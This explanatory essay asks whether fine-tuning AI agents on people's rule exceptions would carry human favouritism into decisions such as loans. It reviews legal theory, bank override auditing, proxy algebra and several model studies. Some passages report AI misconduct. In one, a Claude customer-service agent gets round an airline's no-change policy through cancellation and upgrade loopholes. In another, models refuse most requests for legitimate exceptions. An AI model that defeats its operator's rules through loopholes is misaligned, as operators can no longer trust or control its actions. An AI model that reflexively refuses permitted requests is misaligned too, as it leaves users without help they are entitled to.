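# Does Teaching AI Agents to Make Human-Style Exceptions Import Human Bias?

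## Rules, exceptions and unequal treatment

A bank that lends to local businesses requires a credit score of at least 580. One applicant has a score of 579. The rest of the application is excellent, and the score, which fell because of a downturn the applicant did not cause, will probably recover. A loan officer who approved the loan anyway would be making an exception, which is a decision that departs from a stated rule, score cutoff or guideline.

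In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave this case and nine similar ones to people and to AI models. The models mostly followed the rules where people were more willing to bend them. The researchers then trained two of the models on people's decisions and reasons, which made them more willing to make exceptions. The loan applicant in their scenario has no name, sex or race. Real applicants have all three, and people with the power to bend a rule may bend it more readily for some applicants than for others. An AI agent that learned from these people when to make exceptions could also learn to favor the same applicants.

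A credit score of 580 is also a real cutoff in American mortgage lending. Under *Mortgagee Letter 10-29*, which the US housing department (HUD) issued in 2010, a borrower at 580 or above qualifies for the maximum financing on a government-insured mortgage, while a borrower between 500 and 579 can borrow at most 90% of the home's value. NerdWallet, a personal finance site, lists the corresponding minimum down payments as 3.5% and 10%. On a $300,000 house, a borrower at 579 must therefore put down at least $19,500 more than a borrower at 580. The borrower at 579 still doesn't need an exception, because the mortgage rule has a second tier for that score, whereas the business applicant's bank can only approve or reject the loan.

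### Why rules need exceptions, and why organisations ration them

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, starts from the fact that a rule is a generalisation that serves its purpose only roughly. A minimum driving age of sixteen exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive carefully and some forty-year-olds do not. Schauer calls such a rule over-inclusive because it excludes people whom its purpose gives no reason to exclude, and under-inclusive because it admits people whom its purpose would exclude. A credit cutoff has both faults, since some people with a score of 560 would repay in full and some with 640 will default. Rules also cover cases that nobody imagined, as when a blind customer brings a guide dog to a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign.

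In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that legislators have to write in universal terms even about matters where no universal statement is always correct, so they write for the usual case and accept some error. His remedy, equity, is to decide a case as the legislators would have decided it had they known of it. He compares equity to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. But whoever applies equity has to guess what an absent rule-maker would have wanted, and one person can easily guess differently about two similar applicants.

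Economists explain gaps in contracts in a similar way, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues take that explanation as their starting point. Writing a clause for every contingency costs too much, and nobody can foresee them all. Sometimes one side leaves a gap on purpose. For example, an athlete with an old injury may avoid asking for an injury clause because asking would reveal the injury.

A separate question is how much weight the rule should carry in a case it doesn't fit. A loan officer could treat the 580 cutoff as a rule of thumb and approve whoever looks likely to repay, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. Or the officer could treat the cutoff as a reason in itself, one that still counts when the result looks wrong. On Schauer's account, a rule really exists only when it is treated this second way. Between these two approaches, the officer could look for the best decision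 in each case while counting the value of having a rule as one consideration. Schauer presents the three approaches as points on a continuum, and a bank that permits any overrides is probably somewhere in the middle.

Banks have good reasons to keep overrides rare. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a guide for US bank examiners, treats a cutoff as the point where management has balanced the revenue from more approvals against the losses from more bad accounts. An override uses information that the score leaves out, which may well improve the single decision. But many overrides amount to having no cutoff, and the bank can no longer tell whether its scores work. Some banks compromise by having a person review files that score within a set band.

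A cutoff also has practical advantages. It lets every branch reach the same decision immediately, while an exception takes staff time to consider. And once applicants learn that 579 is accepted, it becomes the new cutoff, and someone with 578 asks for the next exception.

Rules also protect against favouritism, which is the reason for having them that matters most for bias. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, analyse firms that rely on supervisors' subjective judgment of their staff. Supervisors can then act on personal liking, which leads to arbitrary rewards and badly assigned jobs. But discretion does not always lead to favouritism. Aman Rana (2019), using records of the civil service in Punjab, Pakistan, found that senior officials with discretion over promotions chose juniors on merit, although only from the 1990s onwards. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with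 Rules*, argues that both rules and rulelessness can be unacceptable, and defends some room for officials and citizens to soften rules, but this leaves open who would benefit.

### Lenient and harsh overrides

A lenient override is an exception in the person's favour, such as approving the applicant with 579. A harsh override is an exception against the person, such as refusing an applicant with 640 because the loan officer has doubts about the business. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, calls an approval below the cutoff a low-side override and a refusal above it a high-side override in its handbook *Fair Lending* (2023).

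A group can lose through lenient exceptions or harsh ones. Suppose loan officers approve white applicants with credit scores of 570 and turn down Black applicants at 575, when both scores are below the cutoff. The Black applicants lose because they don't get the same leniency. This loss is hard to see, because each of them was below the cutoff and each refusal letter gives a true reason. Now suppose the officers refuse Black applicants at 600, above the cutoff, over weaknesses that they overlook in white applicants at 590. These Black applicants lose through harsh overrides, but they can point to a rule that they met.

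The OCC has its examiners look for both patterns. For lenient overrides, they take the lowest-scoring applicant in the comparison group who got one and look for refused applicants from the protected group who scored as well or better. For harsh overrides, they reverse the comparison. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* also warns that inconsistency in either direction may be unlawful discrimination, though it acknowledges that overrides can widen access to credit.

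Harsh overrides of a rule tend to feel like a larger use of power than lenient ones. Schauer observes that admitting a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" rule seems a smaller assertion of authority than stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs, though he adds that this depends on which official errors one fears more. An organisation that shares this intuition might review its harsh overrides closely and give its lenient ones little scrutiny, which would be a mistake if leniency is what the groups receive unequally.

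Applicants can also get unequal help before a final decision, without any override. In one of the OCC's hypothetical examples, a bank finds a court judgment on a white couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that the judgment no longer stands and grants the car loan. The bank refuses a Black couple with adverse information on their report without discussing it with them. Someone checking a log of overrides might find nothing odd in either file. According to the OCC, such differences are more likely among applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, such as an applicant with a 579.

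### Measuring unequal exceptions

The exception rate is the share of people eligible for an exception who receive one. For lenient overrides, the denominator is the people on the wrong side of the rule. Using all applicants instead can turn the answer upside down. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 100 people score below 580 and 20 of them get loans anyway. In group B, 400 people score below 580 and 40 of them get loans anyway. As a share of all applicants, group B seems to do better, with exceptions for 4% against 2%. As a share of the people who needed an exception, group B does half as well, at 10% against 20%. (Harsh overrides need a separate rate, with the people who passed as the denominator: 900 in group A and 600 in group B.)

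The exception gap is the difference in exception rates between two groups whose cases are otherwise alike. The last condition matters because the ten-point difference between A and B could come from the scores alone. Suppose the officers bend the rule only for applicants who score between 560 and 579, and 80 people in group A and 160 in group B fall in that range. Then 20 out of 80 and 40 out of 160 receive exceptions, which is 25% in both groups, so the gap is zero among comparable applicants.

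DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues report a refusal rate, the share of requests for an exception that a person or model turns down. Every case in their experiment is a request, so the refusal rate is 100% minus the exception rate. This may not hold at a real bank, where someone who scores 579 and doesn't ask for an exception still counts in the denominator of the exception rate but not in the refusal rate. If members of one group ask less often, the refusal rate won't show it.

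American law has two concepts for this kind of unequal outcome. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, for example by approving white applicants at 579 and refusing Black applicants with equal files. The OCC notes that an officer can do this without being prejudiced or meaning to.

A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A bank that made exceptions only for people who had been customers for ten years might have this effect if most of those customers were white. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the US, removed disparate impact from its handbook in July 2025 and no longer enforces it.

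A decision-maker can treat people differently by race even when their race isn't stated, because other details can reveal it. A proxy is a detail, such as a name, a postcode or a turn of phrase, that reveals group membership without stating it. The OCC tells examiners to assume that bank staff inferred a person's group from an easily recognisable surname. Proxies also let auditors run matched-pair tests, in which they present the same case twice with only the proxy changed, such as the 579 file under two different surnames, and compare the answers.

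### What an agent learns from

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In pre-training, developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it when its predictions are wrong. People wrote most of that text, so the model learns common assumptions along with grammar and facts, plausibly including assumptions about who deserves a second chance. Fine-tuning then uses far less data to change how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example inputs paired with the answers they want. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that takes actions as well as writing text. For example, it could read a loan file, look up the bank's policy and send the approval or refusal.

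The answers in supervised fine-tuning can take two forms. A label is a bare yes or no. An explanation adds the person's stated reason, such as "Yes. One point is nothing, and the downturn wasn't her fault." In the experiments of DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, explanations averaged a little over 18 words. Labels show a model only which cases people let through, so it can learn any pattern that fits them. Explanations add the reasons people were willing to write down, but a loan officer who warms to some applicants more than others will rarely give that as a reason.

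Some AI developers already prefer reasons to bare rules, on grounds familiar from Schauer. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic grants that clear rules are predictable, hard to manipulate and not dependent on anyone's good sense, but objects that they fail to anticipate every situation. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has moved from listing principles towards teaching the model why to act in certain ways. Anthropic writes those reasons itself, but when researchers train a model on human exceptions, the reasons come from the people who made the decisions and reflect what they noticed or overlooked.

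Whether this training imports human bias depends on three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether people make exceptions unequally. If loan officers, judges and shop staff bend rules evenly for people with similar cases, a model that copies them has no unequal treatment to learn. The second is whether models trained on those exceptions learn the inequality. A model might learn that missing a cutoff by one point matters less than missing it by fifty, and learn nothing about surnames. It might also have treated groups unequally since pre-training, and the human examples could widen or shrink that gap, so researchers have to measure the same model before and after training on them. The third is whether auditors could detect the inequality. Exceptions are few by design, a gap across a few dozen decisions can look much like chance, and the agent's stated reasons may sound as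 respectable as a loan officer's.

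## How language models have been taught to make exceptions

Before anyone trained a language model to grant exceptions, researchers tested whether one could predict when people would accept them. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) drew on moral psychology studies to create a set of test questions called MoralExceptQA. Each question describes someone breaking a rule in an unusual situation, such as by cutting in line, and the model has to predict whether people would find it acceptable. The researchers also wrote MoralCoT, a prompt that guides a model through steps of moral reasoning taken from cognitive science before it answers. MoralCoT beat seven existing models by 6.2% on F1, a measure that counts both the exceptions a model misses and the ones it wrongly predicts.

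That gain started from a low base. According to DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, models in this earlier work did little better than guessing and tended to predict that people would either always or never tolerate a broken rule.

Later models came much closer to people's judgments on a related task, deciding whether someone has violated a rule. People consider both the rule's wording and its purpose. If a rule bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which models' verdicts on such cases correlated very highly with people's. But a model that judges other people's violations much as we do may still refuse to make exceptions in its own decisions.

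### Ten rules at six levels of severity

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues gave the models that decision in a study last revised in April 2026. It uses ten scenarios, each with a rule and a request that breaks it. Besides the business loan, the scenarios cover shirt returns, university admissions, food stamps, pizza delivery, flight changes, late essays, an executive's phone calls, a red light and a friend's grocery budget. Each scenario has six versions. For example, the loan applicant's credit score ranges from 279 to 579, and the price of flour ranges from $10.01 to $25 when a friend will pay at most $10.

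In December 2024 the researchers recruited 303 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw all ten scenarios, each in one of six versions chosen at random, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 versions. They answered yes or no and then explained why. The median participant finished in just under 11 minutes, or about a minute per decision. The researchers then put the same questions to thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

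When flour was one cent over budget, 92.3% of people bought it, while the models almost always refused. 83.3% of people would run a red light on an otherwise empty road to help someone who had fainted, and 79.1% gave immediate food stamps to a family whose income was one dollar above the limit. When a shirt had arrived torn, 72.7% accepted its return, although the shop's policy required items to be in their original condition. o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, refused the return because the shirt wasn't in its original condition.

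People also cared how far a request departed from the rule. When a pizza customer lived 15 miles outside the delivery area, 90.6% of people refused the order, but 59.6% accepted it if the customer was only a hundredth of a mile outside. Most of the models refused at almost any distance. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, in 48.

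The researchers note that Claude's refusals of shirt returns fell and then rose again as the case for an exception got stronger. People weren't entirely consistent either, refusing a credit score of 479 more often than a score of 429. The researchers re-sorted the versions afterwards to match people's answers. With only 50 people per version, chance could easily produce such reversals, and a model trained on these answers also learns from the reversals.

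### Prompts that changed little

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. The researchers told models to decide by weighing consequences, by following moral duties or by acting as a virtuous person would. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused to buy the flour at $10.01 under all three approaches. When weighing consequences, it argued that the friend might be upset, and when following duties, that the friend had given an instruction. When considering virtue, it appealed to honesty and respect for the friend's wishes.

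The next remedy was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it decides. To measure the effect, the researchers averaged the gap between the model's and humans' refusal rates across all the versions. For the flour at $10.01, for example, people refused 7.7% of the time, so a model that always refused would have a gap of 92.3 percentage points. The average gap was 45.3 points without written reasoning and 40.6 points with it.

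The number of versions in which the model differed significantly from people also fell, from 60 to 51. Some of that drop may be due to sample size, because the researchers made only ten requests per version with written reasoning, compared with 1,000 without it, and a small sample makes a real difference harder to detect. (They call the model GPT-4o-mini in their results and GPT-4o in their methods.) Reasoning ability alone didn't help much either, since o1 and o3-mini were as strict as the rest of OpenAI's models.

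### Training on people's answers

Fine-tuning on the participants' decisions worked much better. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for each scenario, using either labels or explanations.

| Average distance from human refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on labels | 29.3 | 16.2 |
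| Trained on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned far more from explanations than from labels, even though it had only 50 explanations per scenario and 303 labels. After training, it nearly always bought the flour at $10.01, with reasons such as "It's only a penny more". The researchers conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. But Gemini, which had 303 examples of each kind, did slightly better with labels alone. The researchers suggest that a large number of labels can make up for the missing reasons. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why adding reasons would make Gemini do worse.

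These results also come from an easy test. In the second and third rows of the table, the researchers tested each model on the same scenario it was trained on, and compared it with the same group of people whose answers had trained it. A model could do well by memorising roughly how often people said yes at each price of flour.

The last row is more informative because it shows that training on people's remarks about one scenario, such as the flour, changed how a model treated others, such as the credit score. The researchers trained a model on one scenario and tested it on the other nine. GPT-4o's answers were 23.6 points from people's, which is further than on familiar scenarios but much closer than the 42.6 points before training. Gemini's answers were 15.8 points from people's, closer than on the scenarios it had trained on. If the researchers pooled the answers of their ten Gemini models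 before comparing them with people's, the errors of individual models may have partly cancelled out.

The untrained models said no to almost everything, so training could also have brought them closer to people simply by making them say yes more often. To rule this out, the researchers ran a permutation test. They shuffled the six price levels, so that a model's refusal rate for flour at $25 might be compared with people's refusal rate at $10.01, and recalculated the average distance for all 720 possible orders. A model that had become equally lenient at every price would fit people about equally well in any order. For both GPT-4o and Gemini, no shuffled order fitted better than the true one, so the trained models had learned to be lenient in roughly the cases where people were.

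A model that matches people's refusal rates can still treat identical cases differently. About 60% of people would deliver the pizza just outside the boundary, but each person would presumably give identical callers the same answer. A model that matched the group would deliver to six out of ten identical callers and refuse the other four. The trained models could do this because the researchers used a setting that lets answers vary at random. With the randomness turned off, the trained models generally gave the same answer every time and were still far more flexible than the untrained ones. A bank would probably want the randomness off, since two applicants with identical files and scores of 579 should get the same decision. The model would then have to give a single answer to questions on which people disagree.

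The trained models also learned to explain their decisions much as the participants did. The researchers converted the explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, averaged them for each scenario, and compared the models' averages with the participants'. After training, the similarity was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether the stated reasons produced their decisions.

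### What the experiment left out

No scenario names the race, sex or class of the person asking for the exception. Some are short of money, such as the family that wants food stamps and the university applicant who couldn't afford to retake a test, but the researchers never compared how people from different groups were treated when they made the same request. The results therefore don't show whether the participants would have bent the rules equally for everyone, or whether a model would have copied any unequal treatment.

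The phone call scenario comes closest to human bias because the exception depends entirely on who asks. An executive takes no calls after 5pm, someone can only talk at 6pm, and the six versions differ only in who is calling. People refused telemarketers most often, followed by employees, colleagues, friends, the executive's doctor and the executive's child. Putting a child ahead of a telemarketer is reasonable, but both GPT-4o and Gemini were trained on a scenario in which only the caller's identity changes.

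OpenAI's platform rejected some of the training data, which narrows the evidence further. It accepted labels from only four scenarios and explanations from only five: late essays, phone calls, shirt returns, flight changes and flour. That leaves out the business loan, university admissions and food stamps, the scenarios where unequal exceptions would do the most harm. OpenAI doesn't say which examples broke its rules. The researchers guess that the red light scenario failed because it involves physical danger, but that wouldn't explain the loan. Only Gemini was trained on all ten scenarios.

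The people who taught the models were laypeople answering hypothetical questions, and what people say they would do can differ from what they do at work. They also risked nothing by being generous with an imaginary bank's money. The researchers acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely and that people in other countries might make different exceptions.

Participants also had to answer yes or no, whereas a real employee can often ask a manager. *GAIN* (2026), a later set of tests covering hiring, finance, customer support and advertising, lets a model follow the rule, make an exception or refer the decision to a superior. If an agent passed difficult cases to a person, that person would decide who gets an exception.

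### Whether newer models are still this rigid

Developers have replaced all thirteen models since the study began, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the ten scenarios on late-2026 models. The other evidence comes from different tasks and is mixed.

Legal experiments found similar rigidity, though some of the models tested were from the same period. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the law against fairness in the individual case. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. They became somewhat less strict when asked to consider sympathy for the parties, but remained far more rigid than people.

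The law professor Eric Posner described a similar pattern in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In one experiment he discussed, human judges deciding a war crimes case were slightly influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, while AI models simply applied the law. Posner sees this rigidity as a possible weakness, since law students share it and few people would want them as judges. But a defendant whom human judges find unsympathetic might prefer the model.

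Newer models also often refuse to help users get around rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They wrote requests from people facing rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, and when the user had good grounds for an exception, they helped only 22.7% of the time. In more than half of all cases, they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they often refused anyway. This is weaker evidence about loan officers than it looks, because a model might reasonably waive a rule it has the authority to waive but refuse to help someone evade one.

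Anthropic found almost the opposite problem in Claude Opus 4.5 when the model played a customer service agent for an airline that doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets. The rule is nearly the same as the one in DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' flight scenario. The model sometimes got around it by cancelling the ticket and booking a new one, or by upgrading the passenger to a class that allowed changes and then changing the flight. Both methods followed the policy's wording but defeated its purpose. The model often did this for passengers in distress, and when one had lost a family member, it wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. It stopped using these loopholes once Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any route to a change.

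Models can also be generous with a company's money when no rule stops them. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models handle complaints from simulated customers of airlines, hotels, shops and other businesses. One model, Qwen3-32B, offered compensation in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, before it had learned much about what went wrong. Most models offered more for serious complaints, but very aggressive customers could also push them into giving too much. The study had no human agents for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have been less generous.

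The way a company presents its rules also affects how strictly a model applies them. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models judging rule violations were more lenient when a rule appeared within a full set of rules than when it appeared alone. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. Each of the ten scenarios used by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues has just one rule. A real bank's agent would read a long policy manual, so the scenarios may overstate how strict it would be.

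Companies also choose an agent's manner, which can change who gets a refund. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, on product returns where the shop's policy was ambiguous. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. Agents told to be direct refused most often, and those told to be very helpful refused least. Simulated customers who were extraverted or neurotic did slightly better and agreeable ones slightly worse, although the correlations were only about 0.1 or less. So a model can treat customers a little differently before anyone trains it on human exceptions.

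*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a comparison of sixty models, found that newer ones more often hold their position when a user pressures them. If that carries over to refunds and loans, users will win fewer exceptions by persisting than they used to. The finding gives little indication of whether a model would grant a good request the first time.

On this evidence, current models can be strict about a rule they have just read and generous in cases the rules don't cover. A company can make them stricter or more generous by changing the instructions. Training can also make them less generous. When Ng and colleagues trained a small model on good examples of complaint handling, it offered customers about half as much compensation as before, and the quality of its service improved.

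### Training on staff judgment in business

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues advise organisations to collect their staff's decisions and reasons and train models on both. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published by Thinking Machines in June 2026, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater explain how they used their experts' decisions to train a model to sort documents as the firm's investors would. For example, the model had to decide whether a news article mattered to a professional investor.

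Leading general-purpose models got only about half of these decisions right when the prompt just stated the task. Instructions from Bridgewater's expert investors raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. The investors found the decisions easy but struggled to explain how they made them, which limited what they could put in a prompt. Bridgewater then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labels. It reached 84.7% and cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

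DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues used their participants' answers as given in their experiment, while Bridgewater checked its labels from non-experts because it found they were often wrong. It trained a model on those labels, looked for examples where the model still disagreed with the label, and sent only those examples to its experts. This saved a lot of the experts' expensive time.

Bridgewater's model makes decisions about documents, not people. If a bank used the same method to train an agent on its loan officers' exceptions, the check could miss racial bias, because it catches labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. A single odd approval would probably go to an expert for review. But if the loan officers had regularly approved white applicants with credit scores of 570 and refused Black applicants with scores of 575, and the files contained clues to race, the model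 could learn that pattern. Its predictions would then match the labels, and the bank's experts would never see those decisions.

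## Three views of what learned exceptions will do

Researchers disagree about what a bank's applicants should expect from an agent trained on its loan officers' exceptions. Several legal scholars expect automated systems to copy whatever favouritism their training data contains. Other researchers, many of them economists, think a program can be fairer than the people it learned from. An older debate about legal rules suggests writing the exceptions into the rule instead, so that the agent has nothing to learn from the officers. Most of these arguments are older than agents built on language models, so applying them to exceptions takes some work.

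### Copying exceptions copies favouritism

St George's, a London medical school, automated its selectors' judgment more than forty years ago. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes how a member of staff wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview, and adjusted it until its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed out on an interview for this reason. According to the editorial, the program merely reflected the panel's existing bias.

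The programmer deliberately gave women and non-white applicants negative weights to match the panel. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) warns that a system trained on discriminatory decisions can reproduce them without anyone choosing such weights. The legal scholars Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst, Anupam Chander and Sandra Mayson are prominent proponents of this view. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) cites their work as arguing that automation will magnify past discrimination.

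Some algebra shows how this could happen with exceptions. Let h(x, g) be the share of people with case x and group g who receive an exception from human decision-makers. Suppose that loan officers meet applicants in person and know their race, while the model gets only a file. The file contains the case x and some proxies z, such as a postcode, but not the group. A model that fits the officers' decisions well will predict their average decision for each kind of file:

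m(x, z) = h(x, A) × P(A | x, z) + h(x, B) × P(B | x, z)

Here P(A | x, z) is the probability that someone with that file belongs to group A. If the proxies carry no information about the group, this probability is the same for every file with case x, so the model treats both groups alike. If they identify the group perfectly, the model reproduces the officers' exception rate for each group exactly. Real proxies fall between these extremes.

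For example, suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants all have a score of 579 and equally good files. The officers approve 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black ones, so the exception gap is 20 percentage points. 80 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black ones live in the north of the city, and the rest live in the south. An applicant from the north has an 80% chance of being white, so the model predicts an approval rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. For the south it predicts 44%. If it approves people at those rates, it will approve 53.6% of the white applicants and 46.4% of the Black ones. Hiding race therefore shrinks the gap from 20 points to 7.2.

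The share of the gap that survives, 36% here, is the share of the variation in race that the postcode explains. More proxies would raise it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) argues that deleting the protected trait is ineffective because a name on a CV or a person's browsing history can reveal gender. If the officers never meet applicants and guess their race from the same postcodes, the gap may not shrink at all, because the model has all the information the officers had and can copy their decisions completely.

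The calculation also assumes that the model approves 56% of northern applicants at random. If a bank instead had the model always give its more likely answer, the model would approve everyone from the north and nobody from the south. It would then approve 80 white applicants and 20 Black ones, a gap of 60 points, which is three times the officers' gap.

The usual test of success wouldn't detect this kind of copying. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues scored their models by their distance from human refusal rates. If the humans had favoured one group, a model that copied them perfectly would have a distance of zero and score better than one that treated both groups equally. High average accuracy can also hide failures concentrated in one group. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a warning that an algorithm could be 85% accurate on Americans overall and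 still be wrong about the entire Black population.

This argument assumes that people grant exceptions unequally, so that h(x, A) differs from h(x, B). The model also needs enough examples to learn the difference. With 50 decisions split evenly between two groups, random variation typically produces a difference of about 14 percentage points, so a real gap of 20 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The same gap would be obvious across several thousand decisions from a large bank. A small set of examples may therefore pass on less favouritism than a large one, although a model could already have learned some in pre-training.

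### A model can be fairer than its teachers

A model trained on many officers' decisions learns their average, which protects applicants from being assigned a prejudiced officer by chance. Suppose that nine out of ten officers approve 70% of applicants with a score of 579, whatever their race. The tenth approves 70% of white applicants but only 40% of Black ones. On average, the officers approve 70% of white applicants and 67% of Black ones, so a model that copied these rates would put every Black applicant with that score at a three-point disadvantage.

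If the model always gave the likelier answer, though, it would approve everyone and the gap would disappear. The same setting tripled the gap in the postcode example because the predictions there, 56% and 44%, fell on either side of 50%. So a model can be fairer or less fair than its teachers, depending on how evenly they were split, and the risk is greatest in the hardest cases. If all the officers lean the same way, averaging won't remove the bias.

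A stronger argument for algorithms is that people can test them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A manager who says they hired someone for seeming like a "good worker" may be lying or may not know the real reason. No manager can reliably say what they would have done if the same applicant had been a woman. Comparing past decisions often doesn't help, because a firm may have made only ten hires in five years while weighing twenty relevant qualifications.

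An investigator can change one detail of an application and run it through the algorithm again. Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish between the program that scores applicants and the procedure that produced it. People chose the training data, the outcome to predict and the information to include, and an investigator can examine each of these choices. This only works if companies have to keep the records, and the researchers warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Where staff can override the algorithm, investigators could also see from the records when they did.

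This argument applies only partly to language models. Kleinberg and colleagues considered a program that learns to predict a specific outcome from a fixed, stored dataset. A bank that fine-tunes a commercial model can store its own examples, but it usually can't inspect the text used in pre-training. If the agent favours some surnames, the bank may be unable to trace the cause. It can still measure the effect by running a matched-pair test on those surnames a thousand times, which would be impractical with a human loan officer.

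Running the file again also gives better evidence than asking the agent to explain itself. In the lecture covered by the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner warned that the plausible legal reasons an AI gives may not drive its decisions.

But investigators have to choose carefully which details to change. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves that where a proxy exists, two procedures can make the same decision about every real person even though only one counts as biased under a standard definition. A model that refused applicants from the south of the city would pass a test that changed only the race on the form.

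The St George's case supports both sides of this argument. Once two lecturers reported the program, investigators could establish how it scored applicants, which would have been much harder with a panel. The school also admitted a higher proportion of students with non-European names than most London medical schools, 12% compared with 5% at Westminster. The AI Incident Database editorial described this as more worrying than reassuring because of what it implied about the other schools. But the program had been doing all the initial selection since 1982, and nobody reported it until December 1986. Many staff did not know what it contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

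Hiding the group from an agent can also backfire if a person makes the final decision. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to estimate how well test-takers had done in maths. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men, although the women had done better. When the average was gender-specific, the difference disappeared. These are preliminary results from a task with much lower stakes than a loan, but they suggest that a race-blind recommendation could leave a loan officer's mistaken beliefs uncorrected.

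### Learning from outcomes instead of decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that an algorithm trained to predict human judgments will reproduce any bias in them. They would rather train it on what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid. But the bank knows this only for people its officers approved, so biased officers also affect which outcomes the model can learn from. Rambachan and Roth found that this can reverse the bias in the model.

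Suppose each racial group has 90 applicants with a score of 579. In each group, 30 are strong and repay 95% of the time, 30 are middling and repay 80%, and 30 are weak and repay 60%. The officers can tell which applicants are which by talking with them, but the conversation doesn't appear in the file. They approve the strong and middling white applicants, who repay 87.5% of the time on average. They hold Black applicants to a higher standard and approve only the strong ones, who repay 95% of the time.

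A model trained on these repayments, with each borrower's race as an input, would rate Black applicants with a score of 579 as the safer group. The true average repayment rate is about 78% for both groups. The model would overestimate repayment for both, and more so for Black applicants, whom the officers treated worse.

The same thing happens when officers are too lenient towards one group. If they had approved the weak white applicants as well, the white repayment rate would have fallen to 78% and the model would have become stricter with white applicants.

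Rambachan and Roth compare three ways to train a model, and the result depends on what it learns to predict. In lending, they would work like this:

| What the model learns to predict | Whose records it learns from | Effect of more human bias against a group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the borrower repaid | Approved applicants only | The model favours the group more |
| Whether the officer approved the loan | All applicants | The model favours the group less |
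| Whether the applicant was approved and repaid, with refusals counted as failures | All applicants | The model favours the group less |

They illustrated this with New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They removed some of the searches to create versions of the data in which the police were more or less biased against African Americans. As the bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the people stopped, while a model trained on the decision to search placed more.

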